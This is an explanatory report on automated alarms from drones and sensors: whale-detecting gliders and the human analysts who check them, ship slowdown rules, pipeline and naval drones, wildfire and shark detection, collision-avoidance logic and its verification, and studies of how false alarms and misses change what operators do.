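The protocol encourages analysts to report nothing when in doubt. Reporting the 68 uncertain periods would have added 21 correct detections and at least 26 false ones. Even if every period that stayed unclear in the audio was a false detection, reporting them all would reduce expected harm if a miss were more than about 2.2 times as bad as a false alarm. That seems a low threshold for a species with fewer than 400 animals left. But some of the 21 correct detections fell on days when another call may have raised the alarm anyway, and the shipping industry could stop cooperating with the programme after a run of false slowdowns.

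### Did the analyst make it better?

An earlier version worked without an analyst. It counted the calls its software had classified and reported a species when the count passed a threshold. Over 15-minute periods, 4% of its right whale detections were false and it missed 26%. For humpbacks, 23% were false and it missed 62%. With an analyst, false detections fell to nearly zero for both species, while misses fell for humpbacks but rose to 47% for right whales.

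The analyst probably explains some of the difference between the two versions. Humpbacks often make a rising call very like the right whale's. Software that classifies one track at a time can't easily tell the two apart, but a person can see that a rising call fits the rhythm of the humpback song around it. The analyst may not explain all of the difference, because the two versions ran in different waters and seasons, as Baumgartner and colleagues point out.

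Different analysts mostly reached the same scores. Two analysts new to pitch tracks agreed with the experienced analyst on more than 95% of periods for right, sei and fin whales, and on 83 to 89% for humpbacks. The right whale result is weaker evidence because the experienced analyst found no right whales during that deployment, so the three agreed almost entirely on absences.

### What the reviewer ashore can see

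The glider sends at most 8 kilobytes of pitch tracks an hour, which limits satellite costs and reviewing time. An hour of audio at a common 16 bits a sample would take about 14 megabytes. Sent as audio, a single two-second call would use up the hour's allowance. The analyst therefore reviews the calls as lines on a graph, without hearing them.

Saving Seafood (2026), a fishing industry news site, carried a report that an acoustic buoy off Savannah, Georgia, detected its first right whale in January 2026, after two years in the water. Baumgartner saw only two small upticks when he reviewed the detection on his screen. A voluntary slow zone soon followed.

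An analyst can reject false tracks but sees only the tracks the glider sends, and it can send only a limited amount each hour. In 2015 the processor produced about 2.1 million pitch tracks and transmitted 20% of them, and in 2016 it transmitted 16% of 2.2 million. The limit matters most when there are many sounds to track. If humpbacks sing for a whole hour, their tracks can use up the allowance in a few minutes, and the analyst won't see a right whale that calls later in the hour. The stored audio would reveal it, but only after someone recovers the glider, perhaps months later.

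Better onboard software could improve the selection of what to send, but power and space are also limited. Mellinger, describing a sperm whale detector on another type of glider, lists about 1 watt of power, 10 cubic inches of space and a 10-kilobit data packet.

### Orders in Canada, requests in the United States

In Canada, an analyst's decision can slow every large ship in part of the Gulf of St. Lawrence. According to Transport Canada's *Protecting the North Atlantic right whale* (2026), one right whale detection in or near a "dynamic shipping zone" limits vessels longer than 13 metres to 10 knots for 15 days. Another detection in the last 7 days of that period extends the restriction. The Canadian Coast Guard broadcasts the order by radio and posts it online, and a ship that does not comply faces a penalty of up to C$250,000, or prosecution.

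The alarm comes too late to steer a single ship around a single whale. Two hours may pass before the glider surfaces and reports a call, and the analyst and the Coast Guard then each need time. A ship at 20 knots covers 40 nautical miles in two hours, almost the length of one of these zones. The system works because the order covers a large area for 15 days, and an extra hour of checking is a very small part of that time. *Technology Readiness Levels (TRL) for North Atlantic Right Whale Detection* (Kirsch, Weber and Adams, 2025) makes the same distinction and rates real-time acoustic monitoring, on a scale from 1 to 9, at 9 for managing a region and 3 for helping a single vessel avoid a strike with its own equipment.

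False alarms burden people who had no part in the decision. The westernmost shipping zone is about 43 nautical miles long, by its published coordinates. A ship that would otherwise travel at 15 knots loses nearly an hour and a half there, as does every such ship for 15 days. Fishing crews can lose more time. Under Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026 fishery management measures* (2026), one detection, by sight or sound, closes about 2,000 square kilometres to unattended gear such as lobster and crab traps for 15 days. Another right whale detection there between days 9 and 15 closes the area for the rest of the season, according to Indeck, Baumgartner and colleagues in *Glider Surveillance for Near-Real-Time Detection and Spatial Management*. A false detection on day 10 could therefore keep a crew from fishing there for months, though the same mistake might have almost no effect on day 3.

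Over the first four years of the Canadian shipping programme, gliders surveyed for 580 days and detected right whales on 30 of them, which led to 194 days of slowdowns. In summer and autumn, they triggered two to five times as many slowdowns as aircraft did. They did worse in spring than in the other seasons because migrating whales call less.

Kirsch and colleagues report that Canada also imposes a speed limit when bad weather stops the survey flights, and keeps it in place until an aircraft has flown and found no right whales. Most alarm systems instead treat the absence of a warning as a sign of safety.

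NOAA, the US federal ocean agency, declares a voluntary "Slow Zone" after a single acoustic detection of a right whale and asks vessels to avoid the area or keep to 10 knots. *New Right Whale Slow Zone* (2026) describes a glider detection east of Cape Cod on 3 February 2026 that led to a zone lasting until 18 February. Acoustic detections triggered or extended 154 zones in the programme's first four years, and gliders accounted for 51 of them.

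Many ships seem to ignore the requests. The Marine Mammal Commission (2026), which advises the US government, cites a 2020 federal assessment in which a small portion of vessels slowed down in the voluntary zones and none appeared to avoid them. In Canada, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada continues strong protections for endangered North Atlantic right whales* (2026), compliance in 2025 was above 99% with the mandatory measures and close to 75% with a voluntary one. Both countries use the same detection technology, so the gap in protection comes mostly from the response to the alarm.

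This matters because US regulators are considering a proposal to replace the fixed seasonal speed limits with measures that rely more on detection technology. Without the seasonal limits, no speed limit would protect a whale that went undetected. The Commission calls the proposal premature, noting that acoustic monitoring appears to work less well off the mid-Atlantic and southeastern states than further north. In the southeast, mothers with new calves call rarely and softly, and three glider missions there, totaling ten weeks, produced three definite detections.

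### Has any system dropped the analyst?

No right whale programme that slows ships seems to have let underwater drones issue warnings without human approval. *Laurentian Channel (Zone A), Gulf of St. Lawrence, Canada, June 2026* (2026), from Dalhousie University and the University of New Brunswick, is the public page for a glider whose detections can trigger slowdowns. It lists two analysts and shows their daily reviews into September. A glider off Long Island the same summer also had a named analyst.

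Newer detectors could reduce the analyst's work. Hyer, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Robust real-time detection of right whale upcalls using neural networks*, compressed a neural network until it ran on a microcontroller in a satellite-linked buoy, and found that this barely reduced its accuracy. *Efficient Passive Acoustic Monitoring of Killer Whales* (2026) proposes a two-stage detector that abstains when it can't tell which population a call comes from. Its stated aim is to minimise the human effort of verifying detections, which implies that people would still verify them.

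A detector that issues warnings without human review needs a much lower false-alarm rate than one backed by an analyst. Premus (2025) set an automatic right whale classifier on a hydrophone array to allow one false alarm an hour. A person can dismiss 24 false tracks a day without much trouble, but if each one triggered a 15-day slowdown, the speed limit would be permanent.

Human checking can also be fast when the connection is good. WhaleSpotter, which detects whales' blows with thermal cameras on ships and on shore, sends each detection to a remote expert, who forwards the alert to the ship within a minute, according to Nautilus' *Ping You've Got Whale*. The expert has an image to judge, and the ship may still have time to turn. On a glider, most of the delay comes before the analyst receives anything, so surfacing more often would save more time than removing the analyst.

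### Pipelines and subsea equipment

What an inspection drone can send during a mission depends mainly on whether it is connected to a cable. A resident drone is based at a docking station on the seabed. Saipem's Hydrone-R, which Equinor hired for its Njord field off Norway, is one of the first in commercial use. When a resident drone is docked or connected to a cable, it can send video through the field's fibre-optic line, and an engineer on shore can look at a dark patch within seconds. Otherwise, it has to send data by sound or by a light beam that works only over short distances.

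A free-swimming survey drone such as Kongsberg's HUGIN follows a pipeline for many kilometres and stores nearly everything it records. During the dive, it mostly sends the survey ship its position, battery level and any faults, and perhaps a coarse sample of the sonar picture. After recovery, analysts review the full data and mark damage, debris and places where the seabed has washed out from under the pipe. The pipeline's operator may therefore learn of a crack filmed in the first hour only a day or more later. Spahić's experiment with Equinor's pipeline pictures also used stored images, so it didn't test alarms during a mission.

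An acoustic link is too slow for full pictures, but it can carry more than a line of text. At 10 kilobits a second, it could send a small cut-out of the suspicious patch, compressed to 5 kilobytes, in 4 seconds. An engineer could use the cut-out to dismiss a warning caused by an obvious shadow, but it would help much less with a hairline crack.

A false alarm costs less to rule out when the drone is still beside the pipe. A resident drone can go back and film the patch from another angle, using only some battery charge. If the survey ship has already left, checking the patch requires another vessel with a remotely operated vehicle, which typically costs tens of thousands of dollars a day. By the expected-cost rule, a resident drone should therefore report patches at a lower probability of damage than a survey drone whose findings come out after the ship has left.

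It is hard to say how often either kind of drone would be right. Companies announce how long their vehicles have stayed under water and how far they have travelled, but they don't seem to have published false-alarm and miss rates for warnings sent during a mission. A test like Baumgartner's would be feasible, since the drone keeps its pictures. Inspectors could review all of them afterwards without seeing the drone's reports, then compare their findings with those reports.

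### Naval gliders

Navies want gliders to detect submarines in much the same way. In May 2025 Helsing, a German defence company, announced a glider called SG-1 Fathom and acoustic software called Lura. Helsing claims that the glider can patrol for up to three months, and that Lura detects sounds ten times quieter than other AI models can and classifies them up to 40 times faster than human operators. The announcement doesn't include a false-alarm rate or a miss rate, and no independent test seems to be public.

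The claim about speed may matter least. A submerged glider can't use a satellite link, so if it surfaces every few hours, saving a few minutes on classification hardly changes when the alarm reaches a naval operations centre. An acoustic specialist there would normally want to check the alarm but, like the whale analyst, wouldn't have the recording, which is too large to send. A false alarm could send a patrol aircraft or frigate to search empty water, and a miss could let a submarine pass unnoticed.

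Secrecy makes such a system harder to evaluate. One of the gliders in Baumgartner's study belonged to the US Naval Oceanographic Office, and its whale detector was not allowed to record audio. The glider sent pitch tracks ashore like the others, and three analysts could compare their scores, but nobody could check the audio for whales that all three had missed.

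## How well have uncrewed aircraft warned of fires, sharks and collisions?

Aircraft can usually send live pictures, which a submerged drone can't, so a person could check most of their alarms before they go out. The main reason to skip that check is lack of time. A small fire can grow too big within minutes for a drone to put out with the water it carries, and two aircraft on a collision course may have well under a minute to avoid each other. The evidence is uneven. Fire-fighting drones went through eight-hour trials in 2026, and no team met the full goal. Drone pilots have flown thousands of shark patrols over beaches, but people still decide when to clear the water. Collision-avoidance software can act without a pilot, but most of its safety figures come from simulation.

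### Ten minutes to find a fire and put it out

The XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions for new technology, held the finals of its wildfire contest near Nenana, Alaska, in June 2026. Each team had to detect a high-risk fire anywhere in 1,000 square kilometres and put it out within 10 minutes of ignition, without disturbing nearby decoy fires (XPRIZE, 2026). According to XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026), each team had to watch the area for eight hours and deal with up to three test fires without human intervention.

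The decoys were real fires. Mouallem, reporting from the site in *How to win an XPRIZE*, describes University of Alaska volunteers lighting a barbecue or a campfire and standing beside it. A thermal camera that detects a campfire is working correctly, but an alarm about it would be false because the campfire is not a hazard. An early draft of the contest, which XPRIZE put up for discussion, would have made the target fire easier to tell from the decoys, because the decoys would have stayed in place and the clock would have started only once the target fire was moving or had reached 2 metres across. Under the final rules, the clock started at ignition, when a dangerous fire and a campfire can look much the same.

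If the 1,000 square kilometres formed a square, a drone waiting at the centre would have to fly at about 134 kilometres an hour to reach a corner within the ten minutes, even if the fire were detected the instant it started. A person who took one minute to look at a picture would use a tenth of that time. All three teams therefore combined the drones with sensors on the ground.

| Team | What detects the fire first | What checks it | Award |
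|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | Infrared tower and patrolling aircraft | Software that merges the readings, then the infrared sensor on the suppression drone | $1.2 million, plus $1 million for detection |
| Dryad | Network of 170 gas sensors | Drone with infrared and ordinary cameras | $800,000 |
| AURA Foresight | Raised cameras that look for smoke | Small drone with thermal cameras and a laser range finder | $500,000 |

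In Dryad's and AURA's systems, the drone takes the second look and finds the fire's exact position, which a distant camera can't do well. AURA's software estimates the position by following the camera's line of sight to where it meets the ground on a digital terrain map. A camera 30 metres above flat ground looks down by only about 0.17 degrees to see a fire 10 kilometres away, so an error of 0.03 degrees could place the fire 2 kilometres too far off. A second camera narrows down the position before the drone pinpoints it.

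A second sensor is good at catching errors such as mistaking dust for smoke. It is much less useful for ruling out a harmless fire such as a barbecue, because the gas sensor and the thermal camera would both correctly detect burning. To avoid a false alarm, the software needs other clues, such as people standing around the fire or the fact that it isn't spreading.

#### What the teams achieved

Nobody won XPRIZE's grand prize. XPRIZE credits AURA with detecting fire within the 10-minute limit, and Dryad with "end-to-end autonomy". In *Dryad Wins International XPRIZE Wildfire Award for Autonomous Wildfire Detection and Suppression* (2026), Dryad Networks claims that its sensors detected and verified the target fire "in 12 minutes or less", that the system ignored any decoys, and that the suppression drone hit the fire. The contest allowed only 10 minutes for both detection and suppression,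 so the claim doesn't establish that even the detection was on time.

Mouallem reports that Anduril, a large American defence company, failed to detect either of its first two test fires. With less than two hours of its trial left, it chose to try a third time rather than withdraw or only demonstrate its suppression drones. XPRIZE later gave Anduril the detection prize for "rapid and precise multi-sensor detector performance". Even if Anduril found the third fire, it missed two out of three, so the prize isn't evidence of a low miss rate.

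XPRIZE's announcement lists the awards but not how many fires each team found or missed, or how many decoys it mistook for a target. Those counts would be too small to show much about reliability anyway. At 95% confidence, a system that found three fires out of three could still have a true miss rate of up to about 63%, and one that ran for eight hours without a false alarm could still average as many as nine a day. Few teams also remained by the end, since three of the five finalists chosen in January had withdrawn and AURA had rejoined to fill a gap.

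### Why a hot roof looks like a fire

Each pixel in a thermal camera gives a single reading of the infrared radiation from a whole patch of ground, so a small, very hot fire can produce the same reading as a large, warm surface.

Suppose a camera works at a wavelength of 10 micrometres and each pixel covers one square metre of ground at 20 °C. By Planck's law, which relates temperature to radiation at each wavelength, a 70 °C metal roof that fills a pixel gives the same reading as an 800 °C fire 15 centimetres across, which covers about 2.3% of the pixel. This calculation treats the roof, the ground and the fire as ideal emitters, which real ones aren't. The software can't distinguish the roof from the fire, so if engineers raise the alarm threshold to exclude the roof, the software will also miss the fire until it grows.

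Software can reject the roof by comparing its apparent size at a second wavelength. At 4 micrometres, hot objects stand out far more, and the same roof would look like a fire only 2.5 centimetres across, while a real fire would appear the same size at both wavelengths. Anduril's tower and suppression drones carry mid-wave infrared sensors, which cover the shorter wavelength. However, sunlight reflected from metal or water can add enough radiation in that band to look like heat.

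Engineers could also give the software a map of roofs, quarries and other things that get hot every afternoon. But a filter that ignores heat near buildings would miss some of the fires that matter most.

Baydemir warns that controlled burns are only partly realistic tests of fire detection. For the Alaska finals, for example, XPRIZE chose a large, sparsely developed landscape, partly for safety. It presumably had few hot roofs that could be mistaken for fires, so a low false-alarm rate there would be weak evidence of a low rate in a hillside suburb in California, where the drones would be most useful.

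### Who confirms the fire?

In August 2026, Israel tested a patrol drone built by Israel Aerospace Industries that is supposed to find fires within minutes of ignition. According to TechRadar's *Europe burns as Israel unveils wildfire hunting drone*, firefighters set the boundaries of a patrol zone, and the aircraft chooses its own route. It carries cameras and infrared sensors, and its software is trained to spot heat signatures. The Fire and Rescue Authority's command centres would automatically receive the location "once a fire is confirmed".

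TechRadar doesn't identify who or what confirms the fire. Software may do it, in which case the drone raises the alarm without human approval, or an operator may have to look at the video first, which would make only the delivery automatic. The authority's staff are due to take part in later tests, so the procedure may not be settled yet. The report gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and officials haven't said whether fire crews will get the drone.

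Whether the drone can detect fires within minutes, as promised, also depends on the size of its patrol zone. It can fly for up to five hours and cover hundreds of square kilometres in that time. If it took the whole flight to sweep 300 square kilometres, a new fire could burn for almost five hours before the drone passed over it. At that rate, the drone could check every spot once every ten minutes only if the zone were about 10 square kilometres, unless it flew high enough to see a much wider area at once.

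Firefighting drones from Seneca, a San Francisco company, rely on others to detect fires. According to TechSpot, after a camera, a sensor or a 911 caller reports a fire, firefighters upload its coordinates in an app and launch up to five drones, each carrying about 100 pounds of water or retardant. The drones fly themselves but don't decide when to raise a warning, so a false report would waste a flight and an unreported fire would get no drones. *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones* (Zander, 2026) reports that crews in Aspen, Colorado, are training with them and that the drones' effectiveness is still to be determined.

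Routine field use is more modest. *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response* (Hossain, 2026) reports that US federal agencies fly drones to map fires and find hot spots. People already know there is a fire when these drones fly, so a hot spot is much more likely to be real than one found on patrol over a forest with no known fire.

Baydemir recommends that operators keep the power to approve and override, while the drone handles perception and local planning and reports exceptions. Dryad Networks wants to go further and says its observation and suppression drones work without a human operator. It plans pilot projects in 2027 and sales in 2028. A needless flight to a barbecue would do little harm if the observation drone turned back in time, but dropping up to 100 litres of suppressant on the people there would be more serious.

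### Sharks: a pilot spots, a lifeguard clears the water

On Australian beaches, a drone pilot usually watches the live video and decides whether a shape in the water is a dangerous shark. Swimmers get no warning until the pilot tells the lifeguards, who then sound the alarm and clear the water.

Butcher and colleagues (2019), in *Beach safety*, put shark-shaped models in the sea off New South Wales and flew an ordinary quadcopter over them 27 times in three weeks. The pilot detected only 38% of the models. An observer who watched the recordings afterwards detected 50%, perhaps because the observer didn't also have to fly. In murky water, with visibility below 1.5 metres, hardly anyone saw the models 2 metres down.

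These rates are still higher than those for crewed aircraft. In a 2014 experiment that also used models, Robbins and colleagues found that observers detected 12.5% of them from aeroplanes and 17.1% from helicopters. The conditions differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Researchers know how many model sharks are in a test, but nobody knows how many real sharks are present during a patrol, so a patrol's sighting rate can't be turned into a detection rate. *Factors Affecting Shark Detection from Drone Patrols in Southeast Queensland* (Mitchell, Scott-Holland and Butcher, 2022) covers a year of government-run patrols at five beaches. In 3,369 flights, pilots saw 174 sharks, 48 of them longer than 2 metres. Nine were from species that the programme treats as dangerous (eight bull sharks and one white shark), and lifeguards cleared the water four times.

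Software does reasonably well on recorded video. Purcell and colleagues (2022) trained two networks on the New South Wales government's drone footage to recognise ten kinds of object in the sea. On difficult footage from other sources, the networks detected dangerous sharks with about 80% and 78% accuracy, which the group considers comparable to human observers. These figures are hard to compare with the 38% for Butcher's pilot, which includes model sharks that were barely visible or not visible at all, whereas a test on labelled video counts only sharks that someone saw and labelled.

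The Queensland patrols also show that an automatic beach alarm would need to make very few mistakes. If software detected all nine dangerous sharks but gave a false alarm on just 1% of the other flights, it would clear the beach unnecessarily about 34 times. A lifeguard can dismiss most of these false alarms within seconds by looking at the screen, so removing the lifeguard would save very little time.

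New South Wales sends one kind of shark alert automatically. When a receiver on a buoy detects a shark that researchers have tagged, the public gets a message through an app. The tags send a coded signal, so misidentification is unlikely and a person would have little to check. Drones are still needed because the receivers can't detect untagged sharks.

### Graded warnings when animals become nervous

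A drone can also be the hazard. When one flies too close to a herd of zebras, the animals lift their heads, bunch up and may eventually run. *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (Kline, Katole and colleagues, 2025) presents software that warns the operator before that happens.

One network finds each animal in the video and a second classifies what it is doing. The stress score is the share of the group with their heads up:

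S = (animals with head up) / (animals classified)

The operator sets a score threshold with a slider. The indicator is green when the score is below half the threshold and yellow when it is between half the threshold and the threshold itself. If the score stays above the threshold for three consecutive frames, the indicator turns red and a chime sounds. If the score remains high for more than 10 seconds, a prompt starts flashing. The system sends these warnings without approval, but the operator decides whether to pause, retreat or carry on.

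Kline and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 0.5 for animals that are used to people and 0.2 for animals that aren't. In small groups, one animal can change the score a lot. In a group of four, a single raised head gives a score of 0.25, which exceeds the lower threshold. If each animal had its head up a fifth of the time, independently of the others, at least one would have its head up 59% of the time, so the alert would sound more than half the time. The three-frame rule hardly helps, because three frames last only a tenth of a second.

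The software leaves out animals it can't classify with enough confidence. If it leaves out every animal, it notifies the operator that the model is performing badly. Many warning systems lack this feature, and without it an operator could think the herd is calm when the detector is failing.

The test used recordings of seven missions with zebras, giraffes and wild horses. The animals fled in four of them, and the software would have raised an alert 22 to 91 seconds earlier, 51 on average. In a simulation with an operator who reacts within five seconds, the time the animals spent disturbed fell from an average of 14 seconds under manual piloting to 1 second, and the share of usable video rose from 71.9% to 82.8%. The warning times come from real footage, but the improvement depends on an assumption about how the animals would have reacted. The paper acknowledges that whether backing off earlier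 would have kept the herd calm can't be determined from recordings.

### Collisions: working out the alerts in advance

Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. People wrote its rules by hand over many years. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed its successor, ACAS X, with funding from the US Federal Aviation Administration, and generated the rules by optimisation instead. ACAS X has versions for large aircraft (ACAS Xa), larger drones (ACAS Xu) and small drones (ACAS sXu). *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains the method.

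Engineers start with a model of how encounters unfold, based partly on radar recordings of real traffic. In the vertical version, an encounter's state is the difference in altitude, how fast each aircraft is climbing or descending, the time left until they meet horizontally, and any instruction already in force. The model gives the probability of each possible state one second later, because the other aircraft may level off or turn and the pilot may respond late.

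The engineers then assign a very high penalty to a near mid-air collision, which means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They assign a small penalty to an alert, and further penalties to strengthening or reversing an instruction.

Dynamic programming solves the problem backwards. At the moment the aircraft meet, the cost is known, because they are either too close or they aren't. One second earlier, the program considers every state and every possible action, adds the action's own cost to the average cost of what follows, and keeps the cheapest action. It then repeats this for two seconds before, three seconds before, and so on:

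J_k(s) = min over a of [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J_(k−1)(s′)]

Here J_k(s) is the lowest expected cost with k seconds left in state s, C(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next. The results go into a large table, so in flight the computer only has to look up the current state, or average over several states if the sensor data leave the current state uncertain.

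Unlike an ordinary cost threshold, the calculation includes the option of waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an alert a penalty of 5. The chance of a near collision is now 2% without an alert and 0.1% with one. The expected penalty is 5 + 1, or 6 points, for alerting now and 20 points for never alerting, so alerting is better if those are the only options. But suppose there is a 90% chance that the other aircraft will turn away in the next few seconds, and that if it doesn't, a later alert would leave a 2% chance of a near collision. Waiting, and alerting only if the aircraft doesn't turn away, then has an expected penalty of 0.1 × (5 + 20), or 2.5 points, and is the best choice.

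Waiting avoids 90% of the alerts in this example, but it doubles the chance of a near collision, from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the penalty for a near collision were 10,000 units, the expected penalty would be 15 for alerting now and 20.5 for waiting, so the system would alert at once. In practice, the developers ran many simulated encounters and adjusted the penalties until safety analysts and pilots found the alerts acceptable, so the penalties are not estimates of the harm a collision would cause.

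#### How safe it is in simulation

Kochenderfer and colleagues found that their logic led to fewer near collisions and fewer alerts than TCAS. It can reduce both because it alerts early only when waiting would be unsafe. The result depends on the encounter model, and the logic could give poor advice if pilots or drones behave in ways the model treats as very unlikely.

Engineers express the safety of a collision-avoidance system as a risk ratio, the number of simulated near collisions with the system divided by the number without it. For small drones, the industry standard ASTM F3442 allows a ratio of at most 0.18 against aircraft that broadcast their position and 0.30 against those that don't. So for every 100 near collisions without the system, up to 18 or 30 may occur with it, possibly including new ones caused by the drone manoeuvring into another aircraft's path. Near collisions are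 too rare for engineers to measure these ratios from flight records alone.

#### When the aircraft responds by itself

On most airliners, the pilot carries out the collision-avoidance instruction, and simulations commonly use a five-second delay before the pilot responds. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can do it. An automatic response is easier to justify on a drone because the pilot is on the ground, the radio link adds a delay, and the link may fail. With ACAS Xu, the remote pilot can use earlier guidance to stay well clear of other traffic, and the drone can fly the last-moment manoeuvre without waiting for approval. In 2014, NASA tested a prototype with automatic manoeuvres on its Ikhana drone in staged encounters with other aircraft.

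In the last few seconds before a possible collision, an aircraft that waited for human approval would often fail to respond in time. A needless manoeuvre is also brief and usually does little harm, unlike a needless 15-day speed limit or beach evacuation.

#### The neural-network version

The early table for ACAS Xu took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for many aircraft computers of the time. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it, which together needed less than 3 megabytes. But the networks might give a dangerous instruction in a state that nobody had tried.

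The method in *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) can prove statements about how a collision-avoidance network behaves for every input in a range, for instance that it never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. Each network tested contained 300 units that pass on their input if it is positive and otherwise output zero. With each unit fixed as on or off, the network behaves like a linear formula, but there are up to 2^300 combinations. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by splitting a unit into its two cases only when the proof requires it. It proved most of the properties tried and found an input that violated one of them.

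A proof about one instruction doesn't show that a whole flight is safe, because a series of individually reasonable turns can still end in a collision. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) checked complete encounters and found collisions even when the sensors were perfect, the drone obeyed instantly and the intruder flew in a straight line.

The US standard for ACAS Xu, which the standards body RTCA published in 2020, uses tables. The 45 networks were never the operational system, and researchers now mostly use them as a benchmark for faster verification programs. Tables also need checking, because when Jeannin and colleagues (2015) worked out mathematically which instructions are safe in which states, they found states where the version of ACAS X they examined gave an instruction that conflicted with their proof.

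## How do false and missed alarms change what operators do?

Most of the drones described so far send their alarms to a person, whose response depends partly on the mistakes the system has made before. An engineer who has checked forty reported cracks and found only shadows may be slower to check the next one. If she has never known the software to miss anything, she will probably stop watching the footage herself. Experiments with simulated drones have found both effects, mostly when operators were busy, but it is unclear how well these findings apply to experienced people at work.

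### Compliance and reliance

Compliance is how operators respond to an alarm, ideally by dropping other work and turning to the problem. Reliance is how they behave while the system is silent, when they can attend to other tasks instead of checking the raw data. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) take this distinction from Meyer's earlier work on how people respond to warnings.

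False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because operators learn that an alarm may mean nothing, while missed alarms should mainly reduce reliance, because they learn that there may be a problem even without an alarm. In the simplest version of the model, these effects are independent. If a drone often mistook shadows for cracks but never missed a crack, the engineer would be slow to open its reports but could still ignore the live video between them. If it missed cracks but never raised a false alarm, she would open every report at once but keep glancing at the video, and her other work would suffer.

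Operators can also rely too much on automated warnings. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish automation bias, where people follow incorrect advice, from complacency, where they fail to notice that advice is missing. They study the first failure after a long run of correct performance, which is roughly what an operator would face if a drone failed after working well all season.

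### Flying a simulated drone with an unreliable alarm

In experiments that Dixon and Wickens published in 2006, pilots and students flew a simulated drone through a series of waypoints, searched for targets on the ground, and monitored four gauges for system failures. A sound alerted them when the software registered a failure, correctly or not. The gauges had green and red zones, so participants could check an alert at a glance.

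*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, compares results from flying with alerts and flying without any. The alerts were 80% reliable in one condition and 64% reliable in two others. One of the 64% versions caught 94% of failures, but a third of its alerts were false. The other caught only 67%, but few of its alerts were false. At 64% reliability, all four results the report lists were worse than with no alert, by about 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations. Two of the four were statistically significant, one for the version with more false alarms and one for the version with more misses. At 80%, the differences were small enough to be chance.

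The 2005 experiment by Wickens and colleagues used a similar task and tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots in four groups. Each pilot faced ten system failures. The alert prone to false alarms gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the alert prone to misses gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

| | No alert | Perfect alert | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
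| Delay before looking at the gauges, when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures detected, when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Share of time looking at the gauges, when not busy | 13% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Share of time looking at the ground, when not busy | 50% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |

The delays fit the model well. Pilots who expected misses looked at the gauges within 4 seconds of an alert, as fast as pilots with a perfect alert. Pilots who expected false alarms took 16 seconds to look, then spent about 7 seconds longer than the perfect-alert group checking the gauges before responding. When busy, they detected fewer than half the failures, much worse than pilots with no alert, even though their alert had missed only one in ten.

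When the pilots weren't busy, every group detected every failure, and even the unreliable alerts cut the response time from about 7 seconds to 3. So the same alert could help or harm, depending on what else the pilot had to do. The detection rates are rough because each group had only about ten pilots.

### Can false alarms damage both?

The eye-tracking results don't fit the model perfectly. Pilots whose alert was prone to false alarms looked at the gauges twice as much as those with a perfect alert, although the absence of an alert was almost equally trustworthy in both groups.

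Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) designed a more sensitive test in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Thirty-two students used a joystick to steady a drifting ball while monitoring a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in 40 of 80 trials. For one group, the alarm sounded in all 40 of those trials and in 32 of the 40 normal ones. For another group, it sounded in only 8 of the 40 out-of-range trials and never in a normal trial. Both alarms were correct in 60% of trials.

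After a true alarm, the false-alarm group took 1.7 seconds to respond. The miss-prone group took about 0.4 seconds, the same as a group with a perfect alarm, so misses had not reduced compliance. But the false-alarm group also controlled the ball badly before any alarm had sounded, with about twice the error of students who had no alarm. Because the false-alarm group's alarm never missed a failure, these students could have ignored the gauge entirely until the alarm sounded. False alarms had apparently reduced their reliance on the alarm's silence as well.

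Dixon and colleagues suggest that frequent alarms may disrupt the other task, or that people notice false alarms more readily than misses and conclude that the whole system is error-prone. The second explanation could matter even more on a pipeline than in the experiment, where the screen flashed green or red after each trial and the students soon learned whether they had been right. An engineer on shore learns of false alarms far sooner than of missed cracks, so false alarms could reduce her compliance while misses do nothing to correct her reliance.

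Other evidence is closer to the original model. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots perform a tracking task while an alert warned them of approaching aircraft. One experiment used equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and the next used four false alarms for every miss. With more false alarms, the pilots complied with the alert less, but they tracked better and judged conflicts more accurately. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), Schuler pooled earlier studies and ran new experiments, in which people adjusted their response to alarms according to how often alarms were right, and separately adjusted their response to silence.

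The results may differ because the false alarm rates did. The alarm that harmed both compliance and reliance sounded in 80% of normal trials, whereas Wickens and Colcombe's more sensitive alert sounded in 47%. False alarms may mostly affect compliance when they are moderately common, and also affect reliance only when they become very frequent. Nobody seems to have tested this directly with drone operators.

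Lower compliance is sometimes reasonable. Schuler distinguished acting on an alarm immediately from checking it first, and found that people checked more often when the automation was less accurate. If only 4.5% of a drone's alarms are true, as in the earlier pipeline example, an engineer should check each one before sending a ship. The danger is that she checks too late or dismisses an alarm without checking it.

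### Does an alarm need to be 70% reliable?

Wickens and Dixon estimated in 2007 that imperfect alerts improve performance only if they are right about 70% of the time or more. According to Rein and colleagues, the analysis drew 35 comparisons from 16 studies and recorded whether people did significantly better or worse with the alert than without it. A line fitted to these results crossed zero, where the alert neither helped nor hurt, at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63 to 77%.

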